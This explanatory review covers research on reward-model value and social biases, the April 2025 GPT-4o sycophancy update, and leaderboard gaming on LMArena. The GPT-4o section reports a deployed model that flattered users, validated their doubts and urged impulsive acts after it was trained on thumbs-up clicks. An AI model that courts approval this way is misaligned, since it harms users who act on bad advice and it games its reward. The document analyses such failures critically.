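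To compare reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items (things, people or concepts) and say which they rank higher. More than 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million comparisons of over 7,000 items. The researchers had the reward models score the same items as answers to a similar question. The average rank correlation between a model's scores and the visitors' rankings was 0.29, which means they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order.

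Visitors ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The most worrying difference was for "Black people", which visitors ranked about 200th and the models ranked about 6,600th on average. In the one-word test, one model also scored "homosexuals" below almost every other token in its vocabulary.

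Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful responses causes this. If names of minority groups appear often in hateful text, and labellers reject that text, a reward model may learn to lower its score for the names as well as the insults. The researchers didn't test this explanation. The visitors also aren't a representative sample of the public, and unlike the models, they saw pictures and could look up more context. A low rank as an answer to "what is the greatest thing" doesn't show that a model would penalize the same words in an ordinary conversation.

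### Values that come from the base model

Few labellers have probably compared "love" with "freedom" as the greatest thing ever. If the training data don't include that comparison, a reward model's ranking of the two must come from something else. The 2025 audit found evidence that it comes from the base model, the language model that developers train into a reward model, but this evidence was fairly weak after the researchers accounted for each model's developer, size and benchmark rank.

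In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up with dictionaries that psychologists had compiled to study values in text. One lists words about agency, or individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and words about communion, or relationships, such as "love" and "friendship". The researchers had ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma, score these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing in some form, and half for the worst.

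When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences reversed for the worst thing, so the rankings depended on the question as well as the words. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks follow bell curves, a difference of 0.4 means that a random rank from the group that ranked the words higher is higher than a random rank from the other group about 61% of the time.

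Both groups scored communion words highly, so the difference is relative. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher both when prompted for the best thing and when prompted for the worst, which is hard to interpret as a value.

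The difference existed in the language models before anyone trained a reward model. Agency words ranked higher by probability in Llama 3.2 3B than in Gemma 2 2B, and communion words ranked higher in Gemma. This was true of both the versions trained to follow instructions and the original versions, which had only learned to predict text.

#### Why the raw log-ratio had to change

The researchers also treated the difference between Llama and Gemma as a reward, since the log-ratio of any two language models defines one. The raw log-ratio gave useless rankings because tokens that neither model would ever write filled the top and bottom. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4, the log-ratio is log 4, or 1.4. A fragment of code with a probability of 10^−20 under Gemma and 10^−12 under Llama has a log-ratio of 18.4, so it would rank far above "Freedom".

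Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

weighted log-ratio = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the probability under the first model and q is the probability under the second. In the example, "Freedom" gets 0.25 × 1.4, or 0.35, and the code fragment gets about 0.00000000001.

To check that their new measure, the weighted log-ratio, could detect a real change, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer the prompts with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They compared the altered model with the original on prompts left out of the training. The weighted log-ratio ranked all ten words at the top when the conversation format matched the one used in training. One of the seven alternatives did equally well in both formats they tried, but the researchers preferred a measure whose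 ranking exactly reverses when the two models are swapped.

The measure ranked "Freedom" first of 85,517 shared tokens when applied to Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

The weighted measure shows how much each token contributes to the difference between two models' replies. It is no longer an implicit reward in the original sense, and putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula wouldn't give a predicted choice. An excellent answer that both models rarely write would score close to zero.

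#### How much preference data it takes

The public reward models differed in training data and method as well as in base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined. They trained other models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection.

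With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed during the first third of training, as the Gemma-based model's scores rose for words like "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores rose for words like "families", but then stopped narrowing with much of the gap left. In the other runs, the source of the comparisons made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 or more of them to largely remove the gap.

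A third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion words more strongly than Gemma did, and its gap from the other two remained even after training on 100,000 comparisons. The researchers also found a large gap between Llama- and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its values too, so ordinary training on as much data might still close the gap.

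A gap can persist because training does little to reorder "love" and "freedom" in a model that already predicts the recorded choices well. Both models can be accurate on test pairs while disagreeing on questions the pairs don't cover. Where they disagree, at least one must be wrong about how the labellers would have answered. The experiment doesn't show which, because the researchers didn't ask people to rank the words.

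One-word answers are also an unusual test, because reward models learn mostly from full responses and few real questions have a one-word answer. The 2025 audit tested longer answers using a search method that swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. The lowest-scoring results contained similar code fragments, but the highest-scoring ones were often ungrammatical and full of emoji, so they are weak evidence of how a model ranks sensible paragraphs. Neither audit trained a chatbot with the reward models to see whether it talked more about freedom or love.

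Both audits covered only reward models with public weights and at most 27 billion parameters. Companies that train on far more comparisons may have closed such gaps, but nobody outside those companies can run the test. Arena, for example, trained its private reward model on about 50 times as many comparisons as were enough for Llama and Gemma.

### Benchmark rank and social bias

Choosing a reward model with a high benchmark score doesn't reliably avoid these problems. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, including some trained with DPO, on safety, moral judgement and social bias. Among the 24 with a published RewardBench score, higher-ranked models were clearly better at recognizing safe and morally acceptable responses, with a correlation of 0.80. Whether they also showed less social bias depended on the social group.

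One test gives a short context and two sensible continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The table shows how often Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a widely downloaded reward model, gave the higher score to the continuation that contradicts the stereotype. The percentages are converted from the log odds that Ghazaryan and Dönmez report.

| Kind of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotypical continuation scored higher |
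|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite tendencies cancel out. Across the 24 models, those with higher benchmark scores avoided stereotypes more often for race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. The base model seems to matter here as well, since the link between benchmark score and avoiding racial or religious stereotypes disappeared among models built on the same family of language models.

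Models trained with DPO, scored by their implicit rewards, showed almost no tendency either way on gender. They may be fairer, or their implicit rewards, which depend heavily on exact wording, may not be sensitive to the stereotype in these short texts.

Tests of gender bias also give different results. Another test changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job. On this test, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 scored the "she" and "he" versions higher about equally often, yet on the first test it favoured the gender stereotype in 67% of pairs, the most of the five models examined closely. The Skywork model preferred the male version in 73% of pairs, but in only 61% when the prompt explicitly asked for a completion, so a large part of the measured bias depended on the prompt's wording.

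InternLM2-7B-Reward avoided stereotypes more than the other four models, but it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant, stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to continue the text, the model mostly scored the relevant sentence higher, and its overall tendency to avoid stereotypes disappeared.

These tests can't show whether the reward models added the bias or learned it from labellers, because the dataset designers decided which continuation was preferable and nobody collected new human choices on the same pairs. Some labellers might pick a stereotypical continuation because it seems the most likely next sentence, without approving of it. A reward model that correctly predicted those choices would fail these tests.

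## Evidence from deployed chatbots

In most of the studies so far, people judged answers to other people's questions. Users of a released chatbot, however, ask about their own lives and may act on the reply. Companies learn what these users like from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and from public websites where visitors vote between chatbots. Both kinds of feedback were central to public disputes in April 2025.

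### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with every conversation, to limit the damage. A day later it began restoring the previous version. The company published two accounts of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

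OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published principles for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

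OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user plans to ignore a parking ticket because the fine is unfair. One reply praises their courage, and another warns that the fine may grow. Under the old mix of signals, the warning scores 0.25 higher. If each of two changes reduces that margin by 0.15, the warning still scores higher after either change alone, but the praise scores 0.05 higher after both.

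A thumbs-up rates a single reply, so it could in principle provide information about the level of approval, which comparisons between replies to the same prompt can't. But users decide whether to click. If 1,000 people read a reply, 20 click thumbs-up and 5 click thumbs-down, then 80% of the clicks are positive, but nobody knows what the other 975 readers thought. In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned clicks into a reward.

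#### Why OpenAI released it

The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. A small group of users also tried it in an A/B test, where OpenAI looks at clicks, choices between replies and how people use the product. These users seemed to like it.

Before launch, some expert testers said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

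The trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on thumbs-up clicks. If users tend to reward agreement, training makes the model more agreeable and the trial then shows an improvement. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 about testing a model with the same labellers who trained it, and the same problem arises when customers do the labelling.

An average can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose an update raises the share of positive clicks by 2 percentage points in 99% of conversations and lowers it by 50 points in the other 1%. The overall share still rises by about 1.5 points, even if that 1% includes everyone who asked for advice during a crisis. OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. It also said it had only recently recognized how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

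#### Approval now and approval later

The new reward was meant to capture what users liked, and it may have done so, since the trial users apparently liked the result. But the update failed by the stronger standard of long-term satisfaction. Someone who hears that quitting their job tonight would be brave may click thumbs-up immediately and regret it a month later. In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would change how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

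However, OpenAI published no evidence that the users who had liked the update changed their minds, and some people outside the trial may have disliked it from the start. OpenAI withdrew the update after two days of monitoring usage, user feedback and internal signals, because the model's behaviour "wasn't meeting our expectations". The case is therefore stronger evidence that users' clicks conflicted with the company's standards than that users' first reactions conflicted with their later judgement.

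Long-term satisfaction isn't the same as informed approval either, because a user could stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that keeps endorsing a mistaken belief.

#### What caused it

OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an "early assessment". It says that each change "may have played a part" and that the clicks were "likely amplifying" the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

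OpenAI could isolate the effect of the clicks by training the same model with all the other changes and comparing the two versions, but its accounts report no such test. The rollback couldn't isolate that effect because it removed all the changes at once. The explanation is plausible because it fits the laboratory evidence that people sometimes prefer flattering answers, but that evidence doesn't prove it.

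In the May account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It would still consider user clicks, but would no longer let them override signs of such problems.

### Scoring chatbots by public vote

Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena, fits the Bradley–Terry model to entire chatbots instead of single responses. Each chatbot gets one score. On the site's scale, which resembles chess ratings,

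P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(S_A − S_B)/400))

where S_A and S_B are the two chatbots' scores. Leaving ties aside, a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6% of votes, a lead of 50 means 57%, and a lead of 100 means 64%.

An arena score summarizes votes people have cast, so it reflects human choices more directly than a reward model's prediction does. But it averages over jokes, coding problems and legal questions, so it can't show whether a chatbot's answer about a parking ticket is good. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for reward models, so people might not much like even the top chatbot.

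#### Two versions of Llama 4

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Maverick and announced in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that an "experimental chat version" of the model had scored 1417 on LMArena. That version ranked second but wasn't available to download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

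LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the prompts and responses. Meta's experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The name on the leaderboard did include the word "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions.

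In its announcement, Meta describes training Llama 4 in three stages: imitation of examples, reinforcement learning, and a light round of DPO to fix "corner cases related to model response quality". Meta doesn't explain there how the experimental version differed, so it's unclear from this case whether a reward model, DPO or something else produced the style that voters liked.

The difference in rank probably exaggerates the difference between the versions, because many chatbots have nearly the same score. Style may not explain all of the difference between the versions. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. The remaining gap could come from tone and emoji, which the adjustment didn't cover, or from better content.

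#### Testing many versions and releasing one

The Llama 4 release also drew attention to private testing. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about 2 million votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site in the weeks before the release. Google had tested 10 between January and March. Some of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

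Testing many versions can raise a company's published score even if all of them are equally good, because each measured score contains random error and the company can release the version that scored highest. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of 2 identical versions will score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

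To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1069 and 1052. Four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but the argument depends on such noise, because companies can exploit it by publishing only the better result. If the reported intervals, roughly ±21 points, are 95% intervals, the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average.

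The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Simulations by Singh and colleagues showed gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, those gains require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so the two figures can't come from the same assumptions. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

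Arena also pointed out that the error shrinks as new people vote. If the final score pools all the votes, an 11-point gain from the first 3,000 votes falls to about 5.5 points after another 3,000, and to about 1 point once the total reaches 30,000. Noise therefore matters most around launch, when companies announce their scores.

New votes don't remove the advantage if voters really do prefer one version. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of another Cohere model, both of which had done well in internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, though their intervals overlap slightly. A company that releases the higher-scoring version may keep most of that lead indefinitely.

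Arena considers this a benefit of private testing, writing that "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." The Decoder reports that the operators also said that if testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if votes reflect what serves users. But a company could use the same process to choose a version that flatters voters, and that version would keep its lead as more votes came in.

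Companies can also train on data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

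Arena objected that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show a gain in human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the benchmark and the leaderboard. That correlation is based on how the two rank existing models, and it could weaken for models trained on data resembling the test. The experiment shows that arena data helps on arena-like prompts, but it doesn't show how much the data would raise a model's score among voters.

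#### Arena's rules since the dispute

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the results of every private test and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions privately and withdraw them. Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score published before the model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

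The written confirmation addresses the Llama 4 problem, and the fresh votes address the risk of choosing a version that scored well by chance. Neither stops a company from choosing the version whose style voters like best. Arena also influences the models it ranks, because it shares conversations from private tests with the companies to help them improve their models.

### What happens when the rankings control for style

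Arena's operators have tried to separate the effect of style from the rest of a chatbot's appeal. In a method first published in August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. In the simplest version, which uses only length,

log odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ · (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

where β_A and β_B are the chatbots' strengths, L_A and L_B are the lengths of their answers in tokens, and γ is the effect of length, estimated from the votes. Dividing by the total length makes a difference of 20 tokens count for much more between short answers than between long ones. If γ were 1, a 600-token answer would beat a 300-token answer from an equally strong chatbot 58% of the time.

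The full version also counts headings, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

The adjusted ranking estimates how people would vote if the answers were alike in style, which isn't necessarily a better measure of approval. If a chatbot's answers are longer because they contain more information, the adjustment can remove credit the chatbot deserves. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this limitation, which arises because they analysed existing votes rather than varying length in an experiment. Arena now publishes several of its leaderboards both with and without the adjustment.

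In a 2025 follow-up, Arena added emoji and tone, using a language model to classify each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. The experimental Llama 4 and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes the second result to users who asked the chatbot to insult them for fun.

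These percentages suggest that the users who liked the GPT-4o update weren't unusual, but they don't isolate the effect of tone, because cheerful chatbots may also give better answers. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative, and a plain statement that the parking limit is 14 days would count as neutral.

Users' votes depend on a model's intelligence as well as its style. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, modelled chatbot choices with methods used to study consumer demand. Improvements in the models' intelligence accounted for an estimated 61% of the average user's gain in welfare, and 71% for coding. But this approach infers users' benefits from their choices, so it can't show whether they later regretted a choice.

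Votes can also depend on things outside the text. Scale AI's rival leaderboard adjusts for how long each answer takes to load, as well as for length and formatting (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*). A reward model given only the prompt and the response couldn't predict a preference for the faster answer.

### Real stakes and fair comparisons

Arena's voters compare anonymous chatbots, so a famous name can't sway the vote. But voters choose right after reading the answers, and the site's scores don't include what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

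ChatGPT's users had more at stake, but OpenAI's accounts contain no figures from its A/B test. After the full rollout, no group was still using the old version, so users' later decisions could not be compared with those of a control group. Almost everything public about how the update was trained comes from OpenAI, which had to explain the mistake.

A stronger study would randomly assign users to one of two versions of the chatbot, record their ratings, and ask them to rate the advice again after they learned whether it was right. Without the second rating, a thumbs-up for a confident but wrong answer would go into the training data uncorrected.
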